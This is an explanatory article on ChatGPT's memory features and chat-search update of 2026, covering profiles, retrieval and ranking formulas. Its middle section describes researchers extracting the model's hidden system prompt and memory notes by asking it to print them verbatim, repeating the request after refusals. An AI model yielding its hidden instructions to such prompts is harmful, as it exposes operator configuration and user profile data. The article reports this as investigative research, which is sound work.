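# ChatGPT's January 2026 memory update and how it searches past conversations

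## What the January 2026 update changed

ChatGPT's memory features let it use information from a person's earlier chats when it answers in a new one. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI released an update to these features that focused on finding a specific detail, such as a recipe, in an old chat.

In a three-sentence announcement in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT "can now more reliably find specific details from your past chats". It added that any past chat ChatGPT uses for an answer now appears as a source, which the user can open to read the original exchange. OpenAI released the improvement worldwide to subscribers on Plus and Pro, its main paid plans for individuals.

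OpenAI claims the improvement in reliability only for when a user has switched on the "reference chat history" setting and asks for something from the past. It published no figure for how much more reliable ChatGPT became, and its note doesn't explain how the search works.

Before the update, ChatGPT usually refused to say what a user had discussed a year earlier, according to a reviewer's account in TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026). It would reply that it could not see a full year of chat history, and might suggest checking the browser history instead. After the update, it briefly showed a "remembering" message and then answered, with a Sources button below the answer that opened a panel of links to the old chats. OpenAI's own examples, in a post on X that TechRadar reproduced, were recipes and workouts.

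### Why a model does not remember earlier chats

The language model inside ChatGPT learns from a very large body of text during training, and chatting with it afterwards does not change it. Each time a user sends a message, the ChatGPT software gives the model that message and the earlier messages in the same chat, and the model generates its reply from this text. A new chat has no earlier messages, so the model has no record of a recipe it gave someone in another chat last month unless the software adds that information from elsewhere.

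Many people assume otherwise. The programmer Simon Willison called this a common misconception, and observed that OpenAI's 2025 memory feature brought ChatGPT closer to what users already guessed it did. (OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to train later models, if the user allows it. That is a different matter, and it gives nobody a dependable way to get one particular recipe back.)

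The software cannot add everything, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. On 20 February 2026, OpenAI raised the window from 196,000 to 256,000 tokens for users who manually select the Thinking mode, with half for input and half for output. By the usual rule of thumb for English, 128,000 tokens of input is about 96,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. A person whose chats total 2,000 words a day, counting both sides, would fill that in about seven weeks.

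The software therefore has to choose which parts of past chats go into the context window. One method is to write a short digest of the user's chats in advance and give it to the model in each new chat, but a digest has to leave out most of the detail. The other method, which the January update uses, is retrieval. When the user asks a question, the software finds relevant stored text and gives it to the model before the model answers. Retrieval can bring back details such as the exact quantities in a recipe, provided the search finds the right chat.

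### Four features with similar names

ChatGPT has four features that a user could reasonably describe as "remembering my chats". Suppose someone mentioned a garlic allergy while asking for a chilli sauce recipe in spring 2025, and wants the recipe again in January 2026.

Saved memories are a list of separate facts about the user. The allergy might be on it, either because the user asked ChatGPT to remember it or because ChatGPT saved it as useful. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list is separate from the chats, so deleting the chat about the sauce would leave the allergy on the list. The recipe would probably not be there unless the user had asked ChatGPT to remember it.

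The reference chat history setting lets ChatGPT use information from past chats that was never added to the list. With it on, ChatGPT may have gathered that this user cooks often and likes hot food. This information can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" gathers and updates the information, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

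In January 2026, OpenAI improved chat search, in which ChatGPT itself searches past chats to answer a question. When a user asks, for example, "what was that chilli sauce you gave me?", ChatGPT looks for the old chat, reads the relevant part and answers from it. Chat search depends on the reference chat history setting, and ChatGPT does not use it every time. OpenAI states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the response.

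Sidebar search is the box where users search their chats themselves. It returns a list of results to click on, without involving the model. TechRadar's *You can finally rediscover that great bit of ChatGPT conversation* (2024) reported that OpenAI began releasing it on the web on 29 October 2024. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT gets a helpful new search feature*, Plus and Team subscribers had it first, Enterprise and Edu customers were to follow within a week, and Free users were to get it over the next month.

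The original sidebar search found only exact keyword matches in the titles and text of chats, so someone who typed "chilli" could miss a recipe that spelled the word "chili". OpenAI's *How do I search my chat history in ChatGPT?* therefore advises users to be specific. The search also could not look inside canvases, the separate documents that ChatGPT could open beside a chat. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users* (2026) complained that manual search often failed to bring up the most relevant result for people with many similar chats.

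On 14 July 2026 OpenAI replaced the older search with a broader one on every plan. One search box now covers chats, projects, images and documents on the web and in the phone apps, with filters for content type. The older version mainly found conversations and left out uploaded files, projects and generated images, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI added folders and matching on conversation titles. The help page for the older search already listed title matching, so this part of the August change may only have restored a feature the July version lacked.

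The July and January upgrades are separate, though they are easy to confuse because news reports described both as a new way to find old chats. A Free user can find the sauce recipe with the July search, but has to know what to type and then read through the chat.

### The steps that led to it

OpenAI started with saved memories, the list of facts, which it began testing on 13 February 2024 with a small share of Free and Plus users. It released them on 29 April to all Plus users outside Europe and Korea, and Free, Team and Enterprise users had them by 5 September, according to the updates in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024).

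The larger change came on 10 April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the list, starting with Plus and Pro users. European subscribers got the feature in May, but it was off by default. Free users got a lighter version from 3 June 2025. OpenAI said that version gave "short term continuity" from recent conversations, whereas Plus and Pro users got a longer-term understanding.

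The January 2026 update gave ChatGPT a better way to retrieve specific details from past chats, and added a link to check them against. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that memory "references all your past conversations", but this seems to have meant drawing on general impressions. The same April update defined chat history as "insights" that ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve future ones. An insight that someone likes spicy food is enough to shape a dinner suggestion, but it doesn't include the amount of vinegar in a sauce. The refusals that TechRadar described fit this reading, since ChatGPT could have a general picture of the user from a year of chats and still be unable to report what was in them.

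### How far back the search reaches

OpenAI's release note sets no limit on how old a searchable chat can be, though some descriptions of the update suggest one by referring to chats "up to a year old". OpenAI doesn't appear to have removed a limit later, because the note as quoted in Tom's Guide's launch coverage, *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026), has the same wording as the current page.

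The one-year figure probably comes from TechRadar. Its senior editor for AI, a Plus subscriber, asked ChatGPT, "What was I asking you a year ago?" and got a detailed breakdown of old chats, many of them about the films of the director Nicolas Winding Refn. TechRadar therefore ran a headline saying that ChatGPT could remember conversations from a year ago. The test shows that the search could reach back at least that far on one account. The editor chose the one-year span and reported no question about anything older, so we can't tell from this test whether the search could go back further.

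The claim that ChatGPT can now search further back comes mainly from Tibor Blaho, a software engineer who follows changes in AI products. In a 16 January 2026 post embedded in Tech Edition's report, Blaho wrote that Plus and Pro users could now search their full history "back to account creation". Blaho also gave the search tool's internal name and codename, which are not in OpenAI's announcement, so Blaho evidently had another source of information. Still, this is one outsider's report, and OpenAI has not confirmed the phrase. Another user, whose post Tom's Guide reproduced, wrote that ChatGPT could recall intricate details from "years ago", but this is weak support because the user gave no example.

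OpenAI's wording elsewhere is more consistent with Blaho's account than with a one-year limit. The phrase "all your past conversations" includes those more than a year old. OpenAI also states that there is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history, although a storage limit is not quite the same as an age limit.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the search covers the whole chat history for Plus and Pro users, which in January 2026 went back more than three years for the earliest accounts. The only source for the supposed one-year limit is a misread headline. Neither Blaho's post nor TechRadar's test shows whether the search can find a three-year-old recipe among thousands of chats.

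### Which plans have it

The January release covered only the Plus and Pro plans. It left out Free, Go (a cheaper subscription that OpenAI had launched in India in August 2025) and the plans for organisations, which were Business (formerly Team), Enterprise and Edu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the changelog for the Business plan, has no entry on memory between December 2025 and February 2026.

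It is harder to tell who has chat search now, because OpenAI has since made it part of broader memory releases and does not list it by plan. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI made the search of past conversations faster for Plus and Pro users. The same day, it introduced memory sources on all consumer plans, which list the personal material that helped shape a response beneath it. Past chats can appear in that list for Free and Go users too, so ChatGPT uses past chats on those plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began rolling out a further memory upgrade to Plus and Pro users in the United States, and it planned to bring the upgrade to Free and Go users over the following weeks.

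Business users got a similar feature on 25 June 2026. OpenAI says that with memory on, ChatGPT can use relevant context from their past chats, and a Sources list shows which chats it used. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT can also find specific details on request, as it can with the January feature.

| Plan | January 2026 update | Position by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
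| Plus, Pro | Included | Chat search, faster since May |
| Free, Go | Left out | Past chats can inform answers and appear as sources; OpenAI has not announced the January search for these plans |
| Business | Left out | Use of past chats, with sources, since 25 June |
| Enterprise, Edu | Left out | Depends on the workspace; OpenAI has published no clear statement on chat search |

Availability is least certain in Enterprise workspaces, because administrators control which memory features members get, and OpenAI turns the newer form of memory off by default in workspaces set up for regulated industries. Enterprise users can check by asking their administrator, or by asking ChatGPT about an old chat and seeing whether a source appears.

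ChatGPT probably makes some use of past chats for Free and Go users. In the 2025 version, it used recent chats for Free users. OpenAI has not promised either group that ChatGPT will find a particular detail in an old chat, and sidebar search is the only tool OpenAI has clearly announced for doing this on every plan.

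## How ChatGPT summarises past chats, and what the summaries lose

ChatGPT's general picture of a user comes from notes that OpenAI's software writes in the background. Until January 2026, these notes and the saved memories were almost all it could use to answer questions about old conversations. OpenAI has explained the process only in outline, and most of the detail comes from people who got the model to print the notes.

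In rough outline, ChatGPT keeps a user's chats in the history as full transcripts. From time to time, a background process uses a language model to pick out whatever looks useful for later and condense it into short notes or revise existing ones. When the user opens a new chat, the ChatGPT software adds the notes to the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's first message in the context window and also contains OpenAI's standing instructions to the model. The background process later goes through the new chat as well.

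OpenAI does not publish a schedule for the updates. Khemani (2026), who spent a year reverse engineering the memory features of ChatGPT and its competitors, wrote in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* that the updates happen every few days.

Saved memories work differently, because the model writes them during a chat. OpenAI admits in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 post explaining the background process, that this could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The background process draws on many conversations afterwards, so it can pick up things that nobody asked ChatGPT to remember.

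The process also has to write its notes before the user asks the question they will help answer. Someone who gets a chilli sauce recipe in spring might want the recipe again in winter, a list of everything they cooked that year, or nothing at all. The process has to predict which details will be needed, and anything it leaves out will be missing from the context window when the question comes.

### What outsiders found in 2025

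When OpenAI released the first version in April 2025, it didn't say what the notes looked like. Within a few weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger worked out much of this by asking ChatGPT to print the text at the start of its context window. He published the results in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. Six sections of that text were about the user.

| Section | What Rehberger found in it |
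|---|---|
| Model Set Context | The saved memories, each with a date |
| Assistant Response Preferences | 15 notes on how the user likes answers, such as a taste for structured formats |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | 8 detailed notes on long-running themes, some going back to 2023 |
| Helpful User Insights | 14 facts, such as the user's name, city and line of work |
| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 of the latest chats, each with a time, a label of a few words and the user's messages |
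| User Interaction Metadata | 17 items, such as the device, the subscription plan and the age of the account |

The preferences, highlights and insights make up a profile of the user. A lightly used second account had no topic highlights, and its insights section contained only "Nothing yet."

Only the section on recent conversations resembled a record of the chats, and it left out ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger suspected that including them would have taken too much space and made errors and attacks more likely. Similarly, Hayes (2025) found in *How ChatGPT Memory Works* that ChatGPT recalled its own past replies much less accurately than the user's messages.

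In the sauce chat, the user typed a request and ChatGPT replied with the recipe. Even a day later, the notes Rehberger described would have contained the full request but none of the quantities. After about 40 newer chats, the request would have dropped off the list too, leaving at most a mention in the profile.

Rehberger had expected ChatGPT to have a function for searching past chats. Simon Willison had guessed the same, but changed his mind after reading Rehberger's account. Rehberger asked ChatGPT three times about specific, one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and each time it failed to recognise them. ChatGPT also listed seven tools, including web search and image generation, and none of them searched old chats.

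Manthan Gupta reached the same conclusion in December 2025 after questioning ChatGPT in a similar way. Gupta described four layers of context: details of the current session, stored facts about the user, short summaries of recent chats, and the messages in the current chat. Gupta found no evidence that ChatGPT searched older chats. Weeks later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could find details in them more reliably.

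These accounts also help explain OpenAI's statement that there is no storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history. Rehberger took this to mean that the profile draws on conversations of any age, so a chat from 2023 could still affect it even though the list of recent chats stopped at about 40.

### How reliable is a model's copy of its own prompt?

The method works because the notes are ordinary text in the context window, which the model can copy into a reply. Rehberger first asked for an outline that would read "like an index of a book", then asked for the sections one at a time. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) used a prompt shared by Wyatt Walls that asked for all the text under four named headings, "complete and verbatim". The model sometimes refused. Khemani, who used a similar prompt, reported that it could take several attempts.

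When a model copies out its own prompt, it can add plausible lines that were never there, because it generates the copy word by word, like any other text. Rehberger caught some examples. One outline reported "3 memory-wipe events" that had not happened, which the model had apparently inferred from recent chats in which Rehberger discussed memory. In other printouts, the list of saved memories included material from elsewhere in the prompt.

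Still, the model could hardly have invented all of it. The printouts included the size of Rehberger's browser window and the age of the account in weeks, which a model could not guess. Rehberger also checked the findings on a second account. In Willison's printout, the contents are better evidence than the section headings, which the prompt had already supplied. The contents covered database indexing, pelicans and prickly pear syrup, and Willison recognised the interests as real.

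Printouts are much less useful for showing that something is absent, because they look the same whether the model left a tool off its list or the tool did not exist. The case that ChatGPT had no working search in 2025 therefore rests mainly on the failed recall tests. Three attempts by one person would be weak evidence on their own, but they agree with Gupta's finding and with the refusals that TechRadar's reviewer remembered.

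Printouts also can't show how the background process chooses what to write, though Willison's gives a small clue. The insights he quoted in May 2025 were all dated between June and October 2024, while a note in the topic highlights ran to April 2025. OpenAI may have refreshed the sections at different times.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using the data that people export from their accounts, though so far this has provided evidence about saved memories but not about the background notes. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected exports from 80 users and traced 2,050 saved-memory entries back to the messages that triggered them. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without any explicit request that the researchers could detect. They judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, so about one in six was not, even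 though ChatGPT wrote them during the conversation.

### Why the details disappear

The notes have to leave out much of a long chat history, as a rough calculation shows. If someone has had 1,000 chats, about one a day for just under three years, and the average chat is 3,000 tokens long, the whole history is 3 million tokens. That is about 15 times the 196,000-token window that Thinking mode had in January 2026. Even chats a tenth as long would not have fitted, and the window must also hold the current conversation and the reply.

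The notes are far smaller than the window. Khemani reported that his profile had 16 sections and came to almost 4,000 tokens. Condensing 3 million tokens into 4,000 leaves one token for every 750. If every chat got an equal share, each would have four tokens, or about three English words.

A subject that comes up every week can get a full paragraph in the summary, while a one-off chat may get a few words or nothing. Willison's profile, for example, included a note that he "has discussed making schug sauce" (a Yemeni chilli sauce) and tested prickly pear syrup, as part of a general interest in cooking. The note had no ingredients or amounts.

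The note would be enough for suggesting a dinner, but a recipe is hard to shorten because without quantities it only lists the ingredients. Lines of code, dosages and the wording of a letter are also hard to summarise, since their exact details matter. A long discussion about politics is easier because a summary can keep the main argument in a sentence.

Saved memories are just as selective. Dash and colleagues' 2,050 entries came from conversations containing 22,971 user prompts, or about one entry for every 11 prompts. They counted only conversations that had produced at least one entry, so the rate across all conversations would be lower. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found 12,112 entries among 766 users, an average of about 16 each. Typical entries were as short as "User is learning Python."

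OpenAI could make the profile longer, but it would pay for the extra length in every conversation, because the model must process the whole profile each time. Khemani distinguishes this serving cost from the cost of updating the profile. He reported that Anthropic's Claude uses a profile of only about 1,000 tokens but updates it every 24 hours, so Anthropic spends relatively more on updates and OpenAI more on length. Khemani also imagined an unconstrained designer allowing 400,000 tokens. That profile would be a hundred times longer than his own but would still hold only about 13% of the history in the example above.

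### What changed in June 2026

OpenAI calls this background process "dreaming". The April 2025 version worked alongside saved memories, and OpenAI later wrote that it was "never sufficient as a standalone memory system". The upgrade of 4 June 2026 introduced a version that could replace the list of saved memories. Users can switch back to the list in settings.

OpenAI mainly wanted to fix outdated memories. A saved memory stays as the model wrote it until someone changes it. For example, Khemani's list still said he was going to Bengaluru when he was giving a talk in San Francisco. Saved memories could also contradict one another, as OpenAI acknowledged in a post that Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT’s Memory Works* reproduced. In October 2025, OpenAI had started automatically ranking saved memories by how recent they were and how often the user raised the topic, and moving the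 less important ones into the background. This kept the list from filling up, but an outdated memory that stayed near the top would still be wrong.

With the new version, ChatGPT rewrites the notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions a trip to Singapore in July. Once the trip is over, dreaming changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also shows that without this change, when the user is back home in California and asks for takeaway food, ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore that are open at five in the morning.

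The example is convincing only if the trip took place. If the user cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, it would be wrong to write "went" just because July had passed. Khemani described a similar mistake. He used ChatGPT to help choose between Thailand and Turkey for a 2025 holiday, then settled on Thailand in a conversation with his partner. His profile recorded trips to both countries, with overlapping dates, though he has never been to Turkey. Khemani discussed this as a fault of the 2025 design, and OpenAI's post does not explain how the new version tells a planned trip from a completed one.

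OpenAI reports clear gains overall, including a rise from 67.9% to 82.8% on its own test of recalling facts about users, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*.

Plus and Pro users also got twice as much memory capacity. OpenAI does not define the unit, so nobody outside the company can say exactly what doubled. If it was the length of the profile, and Khemani's 4,000 tokens is a fair starting point, the example user would now have eight tokens per chat instead of four. The longer profile might include a second hobby or a fuller account of a work project, but it still would not have room for the recipe.

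OpenAI cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to Free users by a factor of about five, which it said made the release to them possible. The saving matters because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI did not say whether it achieved the cut through shorter notes, less frequent updates, a more efficient model or something else. The method matters too, because shorter notes would lose more detail and less frequent updates would leave the notes out of date for longer.

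### The memory summary is not the memory itself

The June release also added a page called the memory summary, which describes the user in prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. In May 2025, Rehberger had complained that users could not delete what ChatGPT had gathered about them, and could inspect it only by tricking the model into printing it. The new page partly addresses this complaint. Users can type a correction into a box, highlight a passage that is wrong, or delete what the page shows.

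OpenAI's post refers to the page as a summary of the memories that dreaming produces, not as the text that the model receives. The Decoder more or less treated the two as the same, describing the page as a coherent profile that had replaced the old bullet points. Khemani pointed out that the profile is already a summary of the user's chats, and that a language model then summarises the profile to make the page, so a detail has to survive both steps to appear there.

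OpenAI confirms in its help article that the page gives a high-level summary, which may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it. The notes may therefore still include chilli sauce even if the page doesn't mention it. And if the page includes "enjoys cooking spicy food", the model may not have anything more specific to work with.

### Why ChatGPT still needs the old chats

A good enough summary might make it unnecessary to look up the original chat. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT names the camera, its waterproof housing and both flash units before recommending a part that fits. Summaries can apparently keep exact details when these seem likely to matter again, and OpenAI could afford to keep more such details as computing gets cheaper.

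But the camera is a lasting fact about the user, the kind of fact dreaming aims to keep. OpenAI judges the system by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. A system could do very well on all three and still be unable to reproduce a paragraph it wrote in March.

Keeping a note current can remove details the user later wants. Suppose a user planned a week in Singapore, then cut the trip to three days. An up-to-date note should describe the three-day trip, and the better dreaming works, the less of the original plan the note will keep. If the user later wants that plan back, perhaps for another visit, the note won't help, but the old chat still has the full itinerary.

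OpenAI's help article states that memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation". OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends using saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. This works well for an allergy but less well for a recipe, because the user would have to realise at the time that they would want it again.

The history of the products supports the same conclusion, because Anthropic and OpenAI each started with either a profile or a search tool and found that they needed both. According to Khemani, Claude got tools for searching old conversations in August 2025, when it had no profile, and Anthropic started adding one the following month. OpenAI began with a profile and added a search tool in 2026.

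Search can also miss facts that the user doesn't think to ask about, so the profile supplies them. Someone who asks for a new noodle recipe is unlikely to ask ChatGPT to check past chats for allergies, so the garlic allergy needs to be in the context window already. The amount of vinegar in last spring's sauce can stay in the old chat until the user asks for it.

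## How a question leads to an old chat

OpenAI has stated when ChatGPT searches old chats, but it has not explained how the software picks one chat out of a thousand.

Suppose the person who wanted the chilli sauce recipe got it in April 2025. In mid-January 2026 they open a new chat and ask, "What was that chilli sauce recipe from last year?" Answering takes about six steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

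| Step | What happens with the sauce question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | ChatGPT recognises that the answer is in an old chat | Stated by OpenAI in outline; an outsider reported the tool's name |
| Forming a query | The question becomes search terms, perhaps with a date range | Inferred, mainly from how ChatGPT searches the web |
| Finding candidates | The software picks out chats that might match | OpenAI states that ChatGPT finds details in past chats; the method is inferred |
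| Ranking | The most promising chat goes to the top | Inferred |
| Reading passages | The model receives text from the best matches | Reported by outsiders; whether the text is original or summarised is unknown |
| Answering | The model gives the recipe, with the old chat as a source | Stated by OpenAI |

### Deciding whether to search

ChatGPT looks for past context only when OpenAI expects that context to help, so it first has to determine whether a question needs any. It needs past context to answer the sauce question, but not to write a haiku about rain.

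Tibor Blaho's post in Tech Edition gives the most specific account of the mechanism. Blaho wrote that ChatGPT had a new "personal context" tool, named PersonalContextAgentTool and codenamed q7dr546, which it calls for "history-dependent questions". If this is right, the search is a tool call, in which the model writes a request to the tool instead of an answer, the ChatGPT software runs the search, and the model continues with the results in its context window. The "remembering" message that TechRadar saw fits this account, because an app would naturally show a status message while a tool runs.

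OpenAI has not confirmed the name. Tech Edition repeated it but cited only Blaho's post as evidence, so its article is not independent confirmation. The name also supports only guesses about the design. "Personal context" could cover more than chats, and in May 2026 OpenAI did let ChatGPT draw on Plus and Pro users' saved files and Gmail where these were available. "Agent" often means a program that chooses its own steps, so the tool might contain a second model that tries several searches before returning a result.

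Nobody outside OpenAI has published the instructions that tell the model when to use this tool. *ChatGPT's Personal Memory Affects Everything In Responses* (Yesilyurt, 2025) offers a hint by reproducing instructions for a similar tool that searches connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI told the model to use that tool only if the request clearly needed it, and to avoid it when the request was ambiguous or a matter of common knowledge. If chat search has a similar rule, the user's phrasing matters a lot. The words "that" and "from last year" point to an earlier conversation, but "How much vinegar goes in chilli sauce?" gives no sign that there was one.

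Some users worked out from experience that the search runs only on demand. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Memory Has Quietly Changed (Plus & Pro)*, described the feature the day after its release as "retrieval-based", with ChatGPT consulting old chats only when they are relevant. This description agrees with OpenAI's help article but leaves out the background notes, which are still present in every chat. *GPT-5.3 Instant*, an outsider's copy of ChatGPT's instructions from March 2026, lists three sections of personal context given to the model: knowledge memories, recent conversation content and saved memories. ChatGPT can therefore answer a personal question without searching if the notes contain the answer.

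Since 22 April 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to answer some questions without drawing on past chats or memory. This feature, called Fast answers, gives quick replies to common factual questions, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls. ChatGPT uses it when it has a high-confidence answer ready and the question does not need a personalised response. The sauce question clearly needs one, so it should not trigger Fast answers. "What goes in a chilli sauce?" is less clear, because it looks like a general question but the best answer for this user leaves out the garlic. OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT would detect this. Users can turn Fast answers off in the Personalization settings.

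OpenAI made the search of past conversations faster on 5 May 2026 but published no timings. If the search is a tool call, the user has to wait while the model writes a query, the search runs, and the model processes the results. Searching a few thousand short passages takes a computer well under a second, so most of the delay probably came from writing the query and processing the results.

### Turning the question into a query

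The question's exact wording makes a poor search query. Words such as "what", "was" and "that" occur in nearly every chat. "Last year" indicates when the chat took place, but the phrase probably doesn't appear in it.

ChatGPT rewrites questions when it searches the web. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* quoted OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT turns the prompt into a search query and may use the user's memories to improve it. OpenAI's help article gives the example of using someone's location or dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search. This suggests that ChatGPT also rewrites questions before searching a user's chats, though OpenAI has not said so.

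A good rewrite of the sauce question might be "chilli sauce recipe", plus variants such as "chili" and "hot sauce", with a date range from 1 January to 31 December 2025. The model can work out the dates because its instructions, copied in *GPT-5.3 Instant*, include the current date. But some people say "last year" to mean about twelve months ago, in which case a strict range would miss a chat from late 2024.

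TechRadar's test is the best evidence that chat search can select by date. The reviewer asked about a time one year earlier without naming a subject, and ChatGPT linked to chats from the right period. A search for matching words or similar meanings would have had almost nothing to match. ChatGPT might have taken the answer from its background notes, but that would not easily explain the links.

### Finding candidate chats

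The range of past chats that ChatGPT searches seems to depend on the user's plan. Digital Applied (2026) wrote that since June, responses on the Free plan have used a "reduced window of past conversations" while Plus and Pro use all of them, as Blaho had reported in January. Digital Applied is an agency's blog and so a weak source, but its claim fits the lighter version of memory that OpenAI gave Free users in 2025.

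The search must also cover ChatGPT's replies, because OpenAI's examples in January were recipes and workouts, and the details of those are usually in the replies. This is a change from the 2025 notes on recent chats, which contained only the user's messages, though OpenAI did not mention it.

OpenAI has published nothing about the index, the prepared data that makes a large collection quick to search. The description below covers how such systems usually work, and chat search may differ. ChatGPT's separate file search tool accepts queries meant for both keyword matching and matching by meaning, and it can filter by date, so OpenAI is at least familiar with these techniques.

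Most systems start by splitting long texts into passages. A chat about a dinner party might cover the sauce, the wine and the seating plan, and a score for the whole chat would blend all three. Very short passages could separate the name of the sauce from its quantities, so designers often let passages overlap. If each passage is 400 tokens long and starts 300 tokens after the previous one, a 3,000-token chat gives 10 passages, and 1,000 chats of that length give 10,000.

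#### Matching words

For keyword search, a common choice is a formula called BM25. It gives each passage a score based on how often the query's words occur in it and how rare those words are overall:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k × (1 − b + b × L / A) ]

IDF(t) = ln[ 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) ]

The sign Σ means adding up the results for every word in the query, and ln is the natural logarithm.

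| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | The query |
| d | The passage |
| t | One word of the query |
| f(t, d) | The number of times t occurs in d |
| L | The length of d in words |
| A | The average length of all passages in words |
| k | A constant that limits the effect of repetition, typically about 1.2 |
| b | A constant that controls the adjustment for length, typically 0.75 |
| N | The total number of passages |
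| n(t) | The number of passages that contain t |
| IDF(t) | The weight of t, which is higher for rarer words |

If 25 of the 10,000 passages contain "chilli", 60 contain "sauce" and 400 contain "recipe", the weights are 5.97, 5.11 and 3.22. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once adds its weight to the score, so one that contains all three words once each scores 14.30. A word that occurs three times adds only about 1.57 times its weight, which keeps a passage from ranking first just by repeating a word.

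Now suppose ChatGPT spelled the word "chili" throughout the original recipe. BM25 by itself treats "chili" and "chilli" as unrelated words, so the right passage gets no points for that word and its score drops by over 40%, to 8.33.

#### Matching meanings

Embeddings are the usual remedy. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model produces from a piece of text, and the model's training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The software can prepare embeddings for all the passages in advance, then make one for the query and look for the passages closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

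cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u is the embedding of the query and v is the embedding of a passage. Each has n numbers, and u₁ is the first number in u. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². The result is 1 when u and v point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three to keep the arithmetic short. The query "chilli sauce recipe" is (2, 1, 0), a passage about a "hot pepper condiment" is (4, 3, 0), and a passage about database indexes is (0, 1, 3). The condiment passage has a similarity to the query of 11 / (2.236 × 5), or 0.98. The database passage has a similarity of 1 / (2.236 × 3.162), or 0.14. The condiment passage scores much higher even though it shares no words with the query.

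Embeddings work less well for text whose exact form matters, such as an error code or a part number. Two part numbers that differ in one digit have similar embeddings, but a keyword search separates them easily. Many systems therefore use both methods. One example is Personal AI Memory, a free browser extension that saves chats with several assistants. According to ScriptByAI's *One-Click Context Recall Across ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, it falls back on keywords if the embedding step fails, and on embeddings if no keyword matches.

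### Ranking the candidates

Two searches produce two lists, and the software has to merge them. It can't simply add the scores, because a BM25 score might be 14 while a cosine similarity can never exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each chat's position in each list:

score(c) = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

In this formula, c is a chat, r is its rank in one list, and Σ adds up the results for all the lists. The 60 is a conventional constant that keeps first place in a single list from counting too much.

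If the user had also asked in November 2025 how to get chilli sauce out of a shirt, that chat would rank first by keywords, because it repeats "chilli sauce" many times, but only fourth by meaning. The April recipe, with its American spelling, would rank third by keywords and first by meaning.

| Chat | Keyword rank | Meaning rank | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained shirt (November) | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 | 0.03202 |
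| Sauce recipe (April) | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 | 0.03227 |

The recipe scores higher, though by less than 1%. If it had come fourth by keywords, the two chats would have tied. Getting the right chat into the group that the model reads matters more than the size of this margin, because the model can read several passages and identify the one about laundry. OpenAI has not stated how large this group is.

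The formula also favours chats that appear in both lists. A chat that ranks first in one list but is absent from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164. Any chat that ranks 61st or better in both lists scores higher. A recipe that never used the words "chilli", "sauce" or "recipe" could therefore be outranked, even if it was the best match by meaning.

Some systems also favour recent chats. Personal AI Memory halves a chat's weight about every 69 days, according to ScriptByAI. At that rate, a recipe from nine months ago has about 7% of the weight of one from today. This is useful for someone resuming last week's work, but not for a question about last year. If ChatGPT does something similar, it would need to drop or weaken the rule whenever the user names a date.

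A slower but more accurate method has a model read the query together with each top candidate, then rank the candidates. Systems usually do this only for a short list, because running a model on 10,000 passages for each question would take too much computation.

### Reading the passages

Tech Edition wrote that ChatGPT retrieves "the relevant part of that conversation", but did not say whether the model gets the original words or a summary. A summary might leave out the quantities for the sauce.

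In December 2025, Yesilyurt, who works on how brands appear in AI answers, typed "latest ai news" into ChatGPT and examined the page's underlying data. It contained a field called "turn_summary" next to the identifiers of four "summarized" messages. Yesilyurt concluded in an article that ChatGPT was returning summaries of messages from previous chats, and the data seems at first to support this.

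But the text in the field describes the chat Yesilyurt had just had. It begins with the user asking for the latest AI news, covers events from 19 and 20 December 2025, and ends with ChatGPT offering news about SEO (search engine optimisation), finance, cybersecurity or climate AI. The reply on Yesilyurt's screen ended with the same offer, with the four subjects in the same order. The four identifiers could easily belong to this one exchange too, since a web search adds messages between the question and the reply.

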